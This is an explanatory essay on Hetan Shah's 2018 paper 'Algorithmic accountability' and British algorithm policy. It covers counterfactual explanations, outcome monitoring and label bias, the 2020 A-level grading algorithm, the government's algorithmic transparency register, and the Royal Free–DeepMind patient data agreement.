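# Hetan Shah's "Algorithmic accountability" (2018): its proposals and their place in British AI policy

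## The article, its author and its central argument

Algorithmic accountability means arrangements that make someone answerable for an algorithm's decisions and let the people affected challenge them. British MPs, learned societies and regulators debated such arrangements at length in 2017 and 2018. Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians and data analysts in Britain, contributed a six-page policy paper, *Algorithmic accountability* (2018). It contains no experiment or new data, so it must be judged on its reasoning and proposals.

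The article appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, volume 376, issue 2128, under the issue title "The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society". The issue came out of a Royal Society discussion meeting on 30 and 31 October 2017, which the Jean Golding Institute describes in a blog post, *The Growing Ubiquity of Algorithms in Society*. In their introduction to the issue, *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society*, Olhede and Wolfe (2018) place Shah's paper under accountability, next to one by Reed on legal liability. The issue is easy to confuse with "Governing artificial intelligence" (issue 2133, October 2018), a theme issue that the same journal published two months later, which includes Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) but nothing by Shah.

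### Written rules and learned patterns

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a person or a machine follows exactly. Olhede and Wolfe compare it to a recipe. For most of the history of computing, people wrote the instructions themselves. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), Louise Amoore, a geographer at Durham University, gave MPs the example of a mortgage lender who writes a rule that applicants with a particular occupation and income get the loan. Anyone who can read the rule can see why an applicant was refused.

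In machine learning, by contrast, the programmer sets an objective and supplies many examples, called training data, and the software finds patterns in them. In the mortgage case, the examples are records of people the bank has already lent to, and the software works out which combinations of attributes went with repayment, without anyone writing the rule. Nick Jennings, a professor of artificial intelligence at Imperial College London, told the same hearing that programmers now define how the software learns to solve a problem rather than how to solve it, which makes the result much harder to analyse.

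Many of these methods became practical at scale only in the mid-2000s, when computers were fast enough and data plentiful enough. Olhede and Wolfe illustrate the problems they cause with the example of a hiring algorithm that uses the font of a CV. The font may well help to predict whom an employer will hire, but this may be because font choice correlates with gender or ethnicity. An employer who does not know what relationship the software has found has almost no way to tell whether this is the case.

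### A policy specialist among statisticians

Shah told the MPs that he was no statistician and "more of a policy person". According to Birkbeck, he came there "bored" with work in a law firm, took a master's degree in contemporary history and politics and then a certificate in economics, and went on to spend several years in think tanks. He led the Royal Statistical Society for eight years. The British Academy (2019), the national body for the humanities and social sciences, then appointed him chief executive from February 2020. He still held that post in July 2026, according to the London School of Economics' notice of his visiting professorship, *Hetan Shah, Chief Executive of the British Academy, joins DSI as Visiting* (2026). Since 2024 he has also sat on the board of the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending.

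"Algorithmic accountability" recommends new deliberative bodies, among other things, and Shah was helping to build one. In November 2017 he told MPs that his society, the Royal Statistical Society, was involved in a council on data ethics that the Nuffield Foundation, a grant-making charity, was setting up. The council became the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute on data and AI. The foundation put in £5 million over five years, and the partners included the society and the British Academy. LSE credits Shah with helping to found the institute and lists him as a former vice chair. He was also its interim chair for some months from February 2020, as the University of Southampton (2020) reported when Wendy Hall took over. His article is therefore best read as an argument by someone involved in the question of who should oversee algorithms, though nothing about his involvement was improper.

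### Parliament first, the journal second

Shah's ideas reached Parliament before he published them. The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into algorithms in decision-making in February 2017, after Stephanie Mathisen of the charity Sense about Science suggested the subject. That April, the Royal Statistical Society submitted written evidence, *The use of algorithms in decision making* (2017). The society's policy and research manager submitted it as the society's position, so it should not be treated as Shah's own text. But it contains an early version of his later argument, a warning that a loss of trust can badly damage even uses of data that the public supports, such as medical research. The inquiry lapsed when the general election was called, and the new Parliament's committee resumed it.

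Shah appeared before that committee on 14 November 2017, alongside Amoore, Jennings and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. He left the MPs with four requests:

- write to all the major regulators and ask what they are doing about algorithms;
- tell public bodies how good their datasets are;
- strengthen the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law;
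- tell universities to build data ethics into their courses for data scientists.

In the abstract, Shah again discusses regulators, public datasets and ethics training. He does not mention the Information Commissioner's funding, and he stresses that regulators outside data protection also need to pay attention to algorithms.

In March 2018 Facebook banned Cambridge Analytica, a political data company, amid allegations that it had obtained the data of more than 80 million users to help target campaign messages. Amoore had mentioned the company at the November hearing, when the Information Commissioner was already investigating it. The committee called the scandal a test case for data protection in its report, which UK Parliament published on 23 May 2018. It had heard from 21 witnesses and received 31 written submissions, or 78 including those from the earlier inquiry. The European Union's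 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force the same month.

Olhede and Wolfe's introduction is dated 6 August 2018, and the bibliographic record dates Shah's article to September. The article therefore cannot have shaped the committee's report, but his testimony contributed to it. The MPs quoted his view that algorithms are best seen as a ubiquitous technology, "almost as a public infrastructure". They also welcomed the government's plan for an advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, so some of what Shah wanted was already being set up before his article came out.

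### The licence to operate

The reasoning behind the proposals goes in four steps.

1. Algorithms and machine learning can do society a great deal of good.
2. They will do that good only while the public gives them a licence to operate.
3. That licence rests on trustworthiness.
4. Trustworthiness requires accountability.

Shah gave examples of the first step when he spoke to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. He said that development workers were using satellite images to find sites of modern slavery, that drones were helping to stop elephant poachers, and that driverless cars would probably reduce road deaths. In *Research summary*, a digest of the article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Khan (2020) reports that Shah wants people to push for systems that benefit society rather than only screen out bad ones.

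The "licence" in the second step is the public's informal consent to a technology, which the public can withdraw. Weller warned the committee that regulating too much too quickly would stifle innovation. On Shah's account, too little accountability is also a risk to innovators, because a public that loses confidence may stop the technology altogether, including its good uses.

The third step relies on the difference between trust and trustworthiness. Whether a company is trustworthy depends on how it behaves, not on what people think of it, so a clever advertising campaign could raise trust in a bad system. According to Khan's summary, Shah thinks the way to gain trust is to make algorithms more trustworthy, and that asking the public for more trust is the wrong place to start. In *How do we maintain public trust in data innovation?*, a piece for the Higher Education Statistics Agency, he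 similarly called for structures and tools to ensure that work with data is trustworthy and keeps public confidence.

The fourth step is the least explicit. In the abstract, Shah goes straight from trustworthiness to the ways in which people might hold algorithms to account. Presumably the link is that outsiders cannot inspect an organisation's conduct, so they need evidence of it and somewhere to go when it fails. No single device provides both, which explains why such a short article proposes so many remedies. It lists greater transparency, monitoring of outcomes, a right to challenge decisions, a more diverse workforce, codes of conduct, better governance, and firmer bargaining by public bodies that hold data (his example to the MPs was the Royal Free Hospital, which had given patient data to Google DeepMind). *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a later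 paper that includes a review of the literature on AI in the public sector, cites *Algorithmic accountability* for the point that neither a principle nor a mechanism is enough on its own. Shah also accepts that larger problems, including data monopolies and the challenge to democracy, could remain even if all these remedies succeeded.

The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. An organisation may deserve trust but not get it, because people do not notice its good conduct or do not care about the improvements it has made. The papers in that later review also describe likely obstacles to raising citizens' trust through accountability. Shah answers such doubts with a historical example.

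### Genetically modified food and stem cells

Shah told the MPs that his society saw the position of algorithms as slightly similar to the debates around genetically modified foods. According to Khan's summary, the article contrasts genetic modification, where public pushback paralysed progress, with stem-cell research, where careful public dialogue accompanied the research as it developed and adoption was quick.

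GM crops clearly fared badly in Europe, but the cause is less certain. By 2015 more than half the countries of the European Union had banned their cultivation, according to LUX, a lifestyle magazine whose writer blames campaigners for spreading misinformation. *On gene technology and the role of the scientific community* (2025) attributes the crops' poor record to European legislation, which it traces to misconceptions and resistance to new technology. That explanation is compatible with public distrust, since governments tend to legislate where voters are hostile. Shah's argument depends on why voters were hostile, and a lack of dialogue is only one possible reason.

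Rowe and Watermeyer, who reviewed research on public attitudes for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, found that perceived benefit was a consistently strong factor in the acceptance of GM food. The first GM products benefited producers more clearly than consumers. People viewed medical biotechnology more favourably than food biotechnology because its benefits were clearer. Stem-cell research is medical, so Shah's two cases differ in who stood to gain as well as in how much the public was consulted, and comparing them cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

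They may also differ in a way that better supports his argument. In evidence to a genomics inquiry, the Royal Society (2017) credited British leadership on genetic technologies to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the statutory regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research, and to its process of debate over mitochondrial donation. If embryo research is a fair guide to stem cells, the public got a regulator with legal powers as well as a conversation, which is closer to accountability than to consultation.

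GM food poses a more awkward problem for the third step. If the critics of European law are right that the crops were safe all along, the technology deserved trust and did not get it, and Shah's advice to work on trustworthiness and let trust follow would not have helped. The best reply is that people were asking about more than safety. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene-edited crops may be coming to Europe* (2021), a group of plant scientists concede that their profession talked about risk while the public wanted to know who benefits from the technology, who owns it and what impact it will have. The admission carries some weight because it appeared on a site that advocates biotechnology. On this reading, the developers did fall short of trustworthiness, because it involves more than safety. The same is true of algorithms, since a bank with a very accurate credit score still owes its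 customers an answer about whose interests the score serves.

The lesson may not carry over to software. Shoppers who dislike GM food can avoid it if it is labelled, and enough of them doing so will influence a supermarket, but nobody can decline a risk score at the border. Often people do not know that there is anything to decline, so they cannot withdraw their consent. Pavel Klimov of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that a person may never learn that an algorithm has put them in a category and so excluded them from a service.

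The public can still act collectively, and it has. In August 2020, Khan pointed to three major companies that had given up general-purpose facial recognition within six months, and to a government that had just scrapped the results of an exam-grading algorithm (evidently the one used for that summer's A-level grades in England). The plan to collect and share the records of general practitioners' patients in England is a closer parallel to Shah's argument. The authorities deferred it twice in the face of resistance. In *Public Trust, Deliberative Engagement and Health Data Projects*, Bharti, O'Donovan and colleagues (2021) argue that dwindling trust may be the most damaging part of the episode, and that such schemes need a social licence as well as legal assurances.

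These episodes support Shah's claim that a technology can lose its licence, but in each case people could see what was happening. Exam candidates got their grades at the same time and could compare them, and the quarrel over patient records was public. When a program sifts job applications or sets the price of a loan, each person deals with it alone and sees only the result. Fear of a public backlash is therefore a reason for care mainly among the makers and users of conspicuous systems. For less visible systems, the argument for accountability has to rest on what they may do to the people they are used to assess, and someone other than those people has to examine them.

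## Checking an algorithm's decisions

The people an algorithm assesses can rarely examine it, so Shah proposes checks for others to carry out. In Khan's summary, developers should pilot a model on more than one dataset before anyone relies on it, and publish it with its data and metadata (a description of the data's contents and origin). Once the model is in use, someone should monitor it for differential impact, meaning differences in how its decisions affect different groups of people. Anyone treated unfairly should be able to challenge the decision and get redress.

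### Testing before use

A model can do well on data that resemble its training data and badly on other data. Weller told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that academics typically assume the training data represent the cases a system will meet, but that in the real world the data often do not. His example was Google software that labelled people with dark skin as gorillas because few such faces had been in its training data. Amoore described how Joy Buolamwini, a black researcher at MIT, made herself a white mask after finding that the most widely used face-recognition software did not recognise her. Testing on a second, more varied set of photographs would have exposed both faults. Buolamwini went on to found the Algorithmic Justice League, which Khan names as the kind of outside body that a company without its own experts could ask for an audit.

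Adding more datasets helps only if they include data about the people who were missing. Weller described a bank that lends when it is 98% sure of repayment. An applicant from a small minority may be very likely to repay, but the bank has too few records of similar people to be that sure, so it turns her down. Shah put the share of African and Hispanic data in genetic datasets at only 3.5%, which suggests that medicine could have the same problem.

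Testing an algorithm on more datasets will not reveal some faults. Amoore described to the committee an experiment in which a neural network for sorting pneumonia patients by risk learned that asthma was associated with good outcomes. The association was real, but only because hospitals were treating asthmatic patients as urgent cases. Records from more hospitals with the same policy would have confirmed the pattern, and a triage system built on it could have sent those patients to the back of the queue. To catch such a fault, someone, probably a doctor rather than a programmer, has to ask how the data came about.

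Testing an algorithm before use is worthwhile, but a successful pilot does not stay valid indefinitely, and later checks are needed to find a good deal that testing misses. Amoore had traced how an algorithm designed to detect casino fraud came to be used to identify people likely to commit crimes. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches, closely matched official figures after its launch in 2008, but became inaccurate when news coverage led healthy people to search for flu.

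### Code, parameters and design choices

Shah recommends publication but does not expect very much from it. He called transparency "a slightly slippery word" when he spoke to MPs. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, his article states that transparency may be of limited value for machine-learning models and may not even be the key to accountability. He draws there on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose work includes the example of Britain's mandatory annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. The reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. There is also a technical doubt about transparency, and how serious it is depends on what an organisation discloses.

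The most literal way to check an algorithm's decisions is to read its source code. In November 2017 Shah told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee about a New York City bill that would have required every city agency to publish the code of its algorithms. He thought this might be of some use. The city's legislators then amended the bill, replacing the duty to publish with a task force that would recommend how agencies might share information about their automated systems. The task force reported in 2019, and no duty to publish code followed.

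For machine learning, the original bill would have achieved less than it seemed to promise. The code that trains a model is often generic, and Weller noted that big companies give theirs away because their power lies in the data. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Amoore pointed out that AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition model, has 60 million of them, and asked what a legislator or a court would do with such a list. She concluded that transparency was impossible and probably undesirable, and that people needed accountability instead. Olhede and Wolfe, however, observe that accountability is hard to enforce without transparency. Amoore's argument is convincing about parameters, but other information may still be worth disclosing, and Jennings reminded the same hearing that some algorithms can be made understandable.

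One of the MPs told the witnesses that Google had a different objection, which was that full disclosure would help spammers undermine its product. Jennings saw some truth in this, though he thought such manipulation quite hard. Google had reason to worry, since it had published its early method for ranking web pages and spammers had exploited it by paying each other for links. The objection is weaker for many decisions about individuals. A borrower who starts paying her bills on time because she learns that it improves her credit score has not cheated anyone. The objection is stronger for fraud detection, because fraudsters have a strong reason to disguise what they do.

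Kroll rejects the idea that software is inscrutable. Somebody built each system for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use, and outsiders can examine those decisions even if nobody can follow every calculation. He therefore wants policy to require organisations to disclose the assumptions and choices behind a system, instead of explaining each thing it does. Durham Constabulary disclosed such choices in its evidence to the MPs about HART, an algorithm it used to help custody officers judge the risk of reoffending. The force named the type of model and described the training data. It also said that it regarded releasing a dangerous person as the worse error, and so had adjusted the model to hold a few more people who did not need holding. Publishing that choice is far more useful than publishing 60 million parameters, because a citizen can disagree with it without knowing any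 statistics.

### Training data

Shah gave the committee a similar reason for disclosing training data. He said a firm that trains a recruitment algorithm on its best current staff should not be surprised to get back "lots of old white men". Anyone who read a description of the dataset could have predicted the result. In its written evidence, the Royal Statistical Society added that if an organisation names its algorithm but withholds the data, outsiders may be unable to reproduce a decision and therefore to contest it. Training data often include personal records, so publishing them may be unlawful. The society suggested letting researchers study such data in secure settings. Shah also wanted public bodies to demand this kind of openness in their contracts with companies.

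The society doubted that the law could set standards of algorithmic transparency, because technologies and their uses vary so much. Yet in the same submission it asked the government to develop a right to explanation. The two positions are compatible if the law creates that right but leaves the technical form of the explanation open. How useful the right is would then depend largely on what counts as an explanation.

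### Explanations and counterfactuals

Shah thought it was probably too much to ask why an algorithm had made a decision. He preferred a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute who had just published a paper on the idea with Brent Mittelstadt and Christopher Russell, gave the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee an example. A bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells her that it would have agreed at £45,000. She learns one of the criteria without the bank having to disclose its model. She can then contest the decision if the bank has her income wrong, or reapply when she earns more.

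An explanation of this kind can be true and still leave out important information. Several changes might have reversed the refusal, such as a higher income, a smaller loan or a different postcode, and the bank chooses which to mention. The explanation also doesn't include a reason for the £45,000 threshold. Weller warned that demanding explanations may produce misleading ones. An online bookseller used to tell customers that it was recommending a book because they had bought another, but its real method was much more sophisticated and it gave the explanation to make them click. An auditor can at least test Wachter's version by submitting the same application with the higher income.

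Shah's own example was whether an employer would have hired a man with the same qualifications as a female applicant. This question tests for discrimination more than it explains the decision to the applicant, and the test is easy to get wrong. Amoore described American research on software that predicted the outcome of trials. The developers had removed race from the data, but the software found proxies for it. Similarly, if a hiring model is not given an applicant's sex but infers it from career breaks, changing "female" to "male" on the form will not affect the result, and the model will appear fair. A proper test has to change everything that tends to go with being a woman, which requires a theory of what causes what. This is presumably why Shah's recommendation, as Khan summarises it, pairs counterfactuals with causal models.

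### Monitoring outcomes

Shah was most enthusiastic about checking an algorithm's results. He told the MPs that a regulator need not look inside the black box if it can "just monitor outcomes", provided that it says clearly what it will measure. Measuring outcomes is harder than it sounds. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and a program decides whom to accept.

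| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and accepted (56%) | 280 | 168 |
| Not qualified but accepted (4%) | 20 | 28 |
| All accepted | 300 (30%) | 196 (19.6%) |

The program accepts 56% of qualified applicants and 4% of unqualified applicants in both groups. Its overall acceptance rate for group B is less than two-thirds of the rate for group A, which looks like discrimination, but the whole difference arises because a smaller share of group B's applicants are qualified. A regulator might well end its investigation there.

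But someone had to decide who was "qualified". Suppose the label comes from ratings by past managers, who judged group A correctly but overlooked able people in group B. Group B also has 500 able applicants, but the records wrongly mark 200 of them as unqualified. The program accepts only 4% of those 200, or eight people. In total, it accepts 176 of the 500 able people in group B, or 35.2%, against 56% in group A. The program's decisions are the same as before, but they now turn out to discriminate against able people in group B. The acceptance figures alone cannot show whether the labels are accurate.

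The error is common. Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls it "label bias" and quotes the researcher Nyarko, who says that what developers train an algorithm to predict and what they care about "routinely diverge". A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant wants to know whether the defendant will offend again, but police records show only whether officers arrested him again. Hiring data likewise show only whom employers chose. Weller told the committee that insurers are better placed than employers because they eventually learn what happened to the people they insured.

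Even with a perfect label, reasonable people could disagree about the result. In the example, 93% of the people accepted from group A are qualified, compared with 86% from group B, so treatment that is equal by one measure is unequal by another. To accept 300 people from group B without accepting more unqualified people, the employer would have to accept 91% of the group's qualified members. Qualified members of group A, still accepted at a rate of 56%, would then have a fair complaint. Weller said that specialists like to pick one quantity and make it equal, which may not match what the wider community means by fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also describes fairness as a contested notion that covers different moral ideas. Choosing the measure is therefore a political decision, which Shah's proposal would give to regulators.

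Monitoring also does not show why a gap exists. Pavel Klimov of the Law Society cited research in which women saw fewer online advertisements for well-paid jobs than men. A later study suggested that this was unintentional, and that software designed to spread a budget widely had shown the advertisements to more men because they were cheaper to reach than women. Monitoring would have detected the disparity, but finding the cause took further research. A company that does not record its customers' ethnicity cannot calculate disparities between ethnic groups.

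Narayanan (2025) raises a more basic objection in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that discrimination is too narrow a lens for the harm algorithms do. A system that wrongly stopped 5% of benefit payments in every ethnic group would pass any test of differential impact, but the people who lost their money would need some way to get it back.

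### Challenge and redress

Only the right to challenge in Shah's scheme already had a basis in law. Wachter told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Article 22 of the GDPR barred organisations from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone unless the person consented, a contract required it or the law allowed it. People subject to such decisions could ask for human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome. But the right to an explanation appeared only in recital 71, which was non-binding guidance. Wachter very much doubted that a right to contest would mean much to someone who did not know what they were contesting.

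Experience under the earlier law supported her. Klimov knew of no published case in which anyone had used the comparable right effectively. Wachter knew of a few in Austria and Germany, where people had gone to court over their credit scores and got little, because the courts protected trade secrets. But in February 2025, in another Austrian credit-scoring case, the European Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It suggested that telling them how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is very close to Wachter's counterfactual. The ruling does not bind British courts.

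Another weakness was the word "solely". Wachter warned that the safeguards would no longer apply once a human took part in a decision. Guidance from the EU's advisory body on data protection was stricter, counting a decision as solely automated unless the people involved had the authority to change such decisions and regularly did so. That still left cases where people weigh a score but seldom depart from it, and Amoore had seen how hard it was for border guards to go against one. Wachter wanted the safeguards to cover decisions that were "solely or predominantly automated".

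The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened some of these rules in Britain and strengthened others. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means on most lawful grounds, though stricter limits apply if they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act does not explicitly require that information to include reasons. These safeguards cover solely automated decisions, which the Act defines, much as the European guidance does, as those that lack "meaningful human involvement". They still apply if a clerk approves every score without thinking, but not if an officer considers each score and nearly always follows it. Shah's right to challenge has survived, but more decisions are now automated, and people must start the challenge themselves.

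### The 2020 exam grades

The algorithm that graded England's A-levels in August 2020 went through several of the checks that Shah recommends, but the government scrapped its results within days. Because exams were cancelled during the pandemic, Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. For most classes, its model calculated a spread of grades, based largely on the school's results in earlier years, and assigned them in rank order. Ofqual had tested several models on the previous year's data. It published a long technical report, compared results across social groups, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

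Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. The averages for large groups did not show how the method affected individuals. An outstanding pupil at a school that had never produced top grades was unlikely to get one. In very small classes, which are more common in private schools, pupils kept their teachers' estimates. An honest counterfactual explanation would have been damning, because many pupils would have learned that they would have got an A if earlier pupils at their school had done better.

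The full technical report appeared on the day of the results, too late to help. The Royal Statistical Society, which Shah had left by then, had offered two experts in the spring, but they would not accept Ofqual's confidentiality terms. Pupils had no direct right to contest their place in the ranking, and appeals had to go through their schools. An effective appeal would have had to question the method itself, because for many pupils the model had worked as its designers intended. The case is therefore evidence against relying on pilots and group statistics, and it supports Shah's view that no single check is enough.

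### The government's register of algorithms

Publication has gone furthest in central government. The MPs who heard Shah recommended in 2018 that ministers publish a list of the algorithms with significant effects in their departments. The government has had a template for this since the beginning of 2022, according to its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Public bodies use the template, called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) announced a March 2024 revision that separated information about models more clearly from information about datasets. Shah had wanted both kinds of information.

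Few bodies took part while the standard was voluntary. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. By May 2025 the public repository held 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, written after the end of 2025, gives a total of 125. The highest count, from the Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an undated private compilation, is 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each.

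The register's completeness depends on what it is supposed to cover. Departments had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, records of all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year, and the OECD page reports that they did. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, or any tools that departments had failed to identify. In a written answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said the standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Relevant arm's-length bodies now have to publish too, subject to exemptions, but the standard is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, as another answer on the same site, *Artificial Intelligence*, confirms. A police force with a tool like Durham's HART therefore does not have to publish a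 record of it, and the register has never covered private lenders or employers.

In March 2026 the Government Digital Service assessed how well the records increase public understanding of algorithmic tools and trust in their use, according to its roadmap page *Working in the open*. Shah puts trustworthiness before trust, so by his reasoning a better measure would be whether anyone has used a record to get a decision changed. It would be difficult to use a record this way because it describes a tool only in general. A claimant who has lost a benefit needs to know whether the tool was used in her case, what result it gave and what would have changed that result.

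## Negotiating with companies over public data

A public body can ask a company for far more before signing a contract than after. In the abstract of *Algorithmic accountability*, Shah argues that public bodies holding datasets should be more confident in negotiating with companies. He explained his reasoning most fully to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. He expected a growing number of companies to offer algorithms, while only the public sector holds NHS, tax and benefits records. Suppliers can do nothing in public policy without those records, so they need the public body more than it needs any one of them. In his view, public bodies do not use this advantage because they lack confidence and think "the magic lies with the private sector".

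Shah had also written about such deals in *Nature* in 2017, in *The DeepMind debacle demands dialogue on data*. Between them, the article and his evidence contain six pieces of advice for a public negotiator:

1. Recognise what the data are worth.
2. Assess the effect on privacy before handing anything over.
3. Share only the data that the task needs, and write the limits into the agreement.
4. Refuse exclusive contracts, so that other suppliers can use the data too.
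5. Contract in the open, so that outsiders can question the deal.
6. Require the supplier to let people see how its algorithm is working.

The first is hard because a hospital's records have no market price, and their value depends on what a buyer can make from them. The think tank Reform suggested that the NHS and companies share profits and risks, which would spare a hospital from guessing a price in advance. But a share of the profits would also give the hospital a reason to hand over more data than the task needs.

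### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Shah's main example is a deal that went against most of this advice. In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust signed an agreement with Google, the owner of the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind was to build Streams, an app to alert clinicians to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. The trust gave DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients.

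Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, examined the documents. The records covered every admission and discharge over more than five years, including visits for broken bones. Nobody told the patients or asked for their consent. The trust estimated that kidney injury affects a little over one in six in-patients, so most of the records probably belonged to people who would never need treatment for it. DeepMind and the trust publicly mentioned only kidney injury, but their eight-page agreement let the company build tools for a wide range of illnesses. The trust received no money for the data. The public did not know how much data the trust had shared until a *New Scientist* investigation in April 2016.

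By two accounts, the trust's privacy assessment came too late to influence the terms of its agreement with DeepMind. Powles and Hodson date the start of the assessment to 8 October 2015, nine days after the signing. According to the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the trust carried it out only after DeepMind had received patient data.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. Its press release, *Royal Free* (2017), says that patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. Digital Health reported that the Commissioner's letter to the trust called the number of records "excessive". She asked the trust to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for the project, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. She did not fine it, although the law allowed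 fines of up to £500,000. Shah thought that this "rap on the knuckles" would hardly deter worse misuse. The law may have left the Commissioner little choice, since a fine required a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), finds it hard to see how the trust's failure could have qualified.

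Suleyman and King (2017) replied for DeepMind on the day of the ruling in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*. They wrote that nurses were saving up to two hours a day with Streams, and that the ICO had raised no concern about the security of the data. They also admitted that the company had thought of its work as technology for clinicians and had neglected its accountability to patients and the public, writing "We got that wrong". DeepMind had by then replaced the 2015 agreement with a much more detailed one and published it. They stressed that the ICO had treated DeepMind as a "data processor", a company that only follows the hospital's instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind decided enough for itself to share legal responsibility for the data.

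Streams detected kidney injury using a formula that the NHS had published for general use in 2014, not machine learning, and sent the resulting alerts to clinicians' phones with some of the patient's history. DeepMind had not ruled out adding AI later, and in July 2017 Suleyman and King still described AI-powered alerts as a future possibility. The NHS already had the algorithm, so what the trust got in return for its data was a well-designed way of delivering the results.

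This affects how well Shah's best-known phrase fits the case. He told the MPs that the trust had been "seduced by the magic of the algorithm company", which is accurate. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, reported this as "seduced by the algorithm", which is not quite what happened. Powles and Hodson quote a memorandum of January 2016 that lists "reputational gain" from an alliance with such a prominent partner among the trust's reasons for working with DeepMind. In *Nature*, Shah called the product "a relatively simple app" and questioned whether a company owned by Google was best suited to make it. But he was less careful in May 2018, when he used the Royal Free to warn civil servants about "the magic of the algorithm" itself, in the Royal Statistical Society's *New recommendations for utilising public sector data*. The case is good evidence for sharing less and publishing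 more, but weaker evidence about the value of data for machine learning. The 2015 agreement would, however, have let DeepMind go much further than it did.

Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million. A High Court judge struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024 (*Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, 2024). The UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains that the claim failed because of its form. Everyone in a representative action must have the same interest, so the court had to consider the weakest case in the group, that of someone who had been to hospital once, about nothing sensitive, and had perhaps posted about it on social media. Such a person might have no reasonable expectation of privacy, so the claim failed for everyone. The court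 did not rule that the transfer had been lawful. Prismall's barristers, Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024), quote its remark that a claim like this is "always going to be very difficult to bring". Patients are therefore unlikely to be able to correct a bad deal afterwards by suing together, which makes the original terms more important.

### Does the power lie in the data?

In the same statement of May 2018, Shah told civil servants that "the power lies in the data not in the algorithm". Jennings had similarly said at the hearing that machine-learning algorithms were not the clever part and that applying them to data was what mattered. The claim seems too simple, for several reasons.

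The NHS as a whole holds the monopoly, but the Royal Free negotiated alone. A company that dislikes one hospital's terms can approach another, so each hospital has a reason to offer slightly better terms than its neighbour. Companies can also get records from other health services. In 2019 DeepMind published a machine-learning model that predicted kidney injury, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Around 94% of them were men, which is a serious defect in a model meant for everyone. The NHS can still offer records from the whole population.

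Data also need work before anyone can learn from them. King told the MPs that NHS datasets were so disconnected and uncleaned that DeepMind had spent many months making them usable. A hospital that cannot do this work itself needs a supplier who can, and the supplier's work will account for part of the dataset's value.

Amoore objected more directly, saying she did not want the MPs to leave "with the impression that the data is entirely separate from the algorithm". She said developers keep adjusting a model after its release, using new data. If so, a supplier gains from a hospital's patient data for as long as it runs the system, and may keep what it has learned when the contract ends. The contract should therefore cover not only the first transfer of data but also who owns the improvements and how the hospital can leave or carry on without the supplier. The last point matters in practice,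 since Google announced in 2021 that it was shutting Streams down.

Early access can bring a lasting advantage even without an exclusive contract. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* compares public datasets to land and fossil fuels, where the first company to exploit a public resource gains a lead. Refusing exclusivity keeps the data available to competitors, but by the time they arrive, the first supplier may have years of experience and a product that staff are used to.

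Jennings had a different reservation, that some data are best released openly. Anyone can use a bus timetable without harming passengers, and the more developers who have it, the better. A public body that publishes such data loses bargaining power over them, but has little reason to want it. For sensitive data that public bodies can't publish, Jennings wanted more sophisticated ways of sharing that protect privacy. Shah's advice is really about these datasets.

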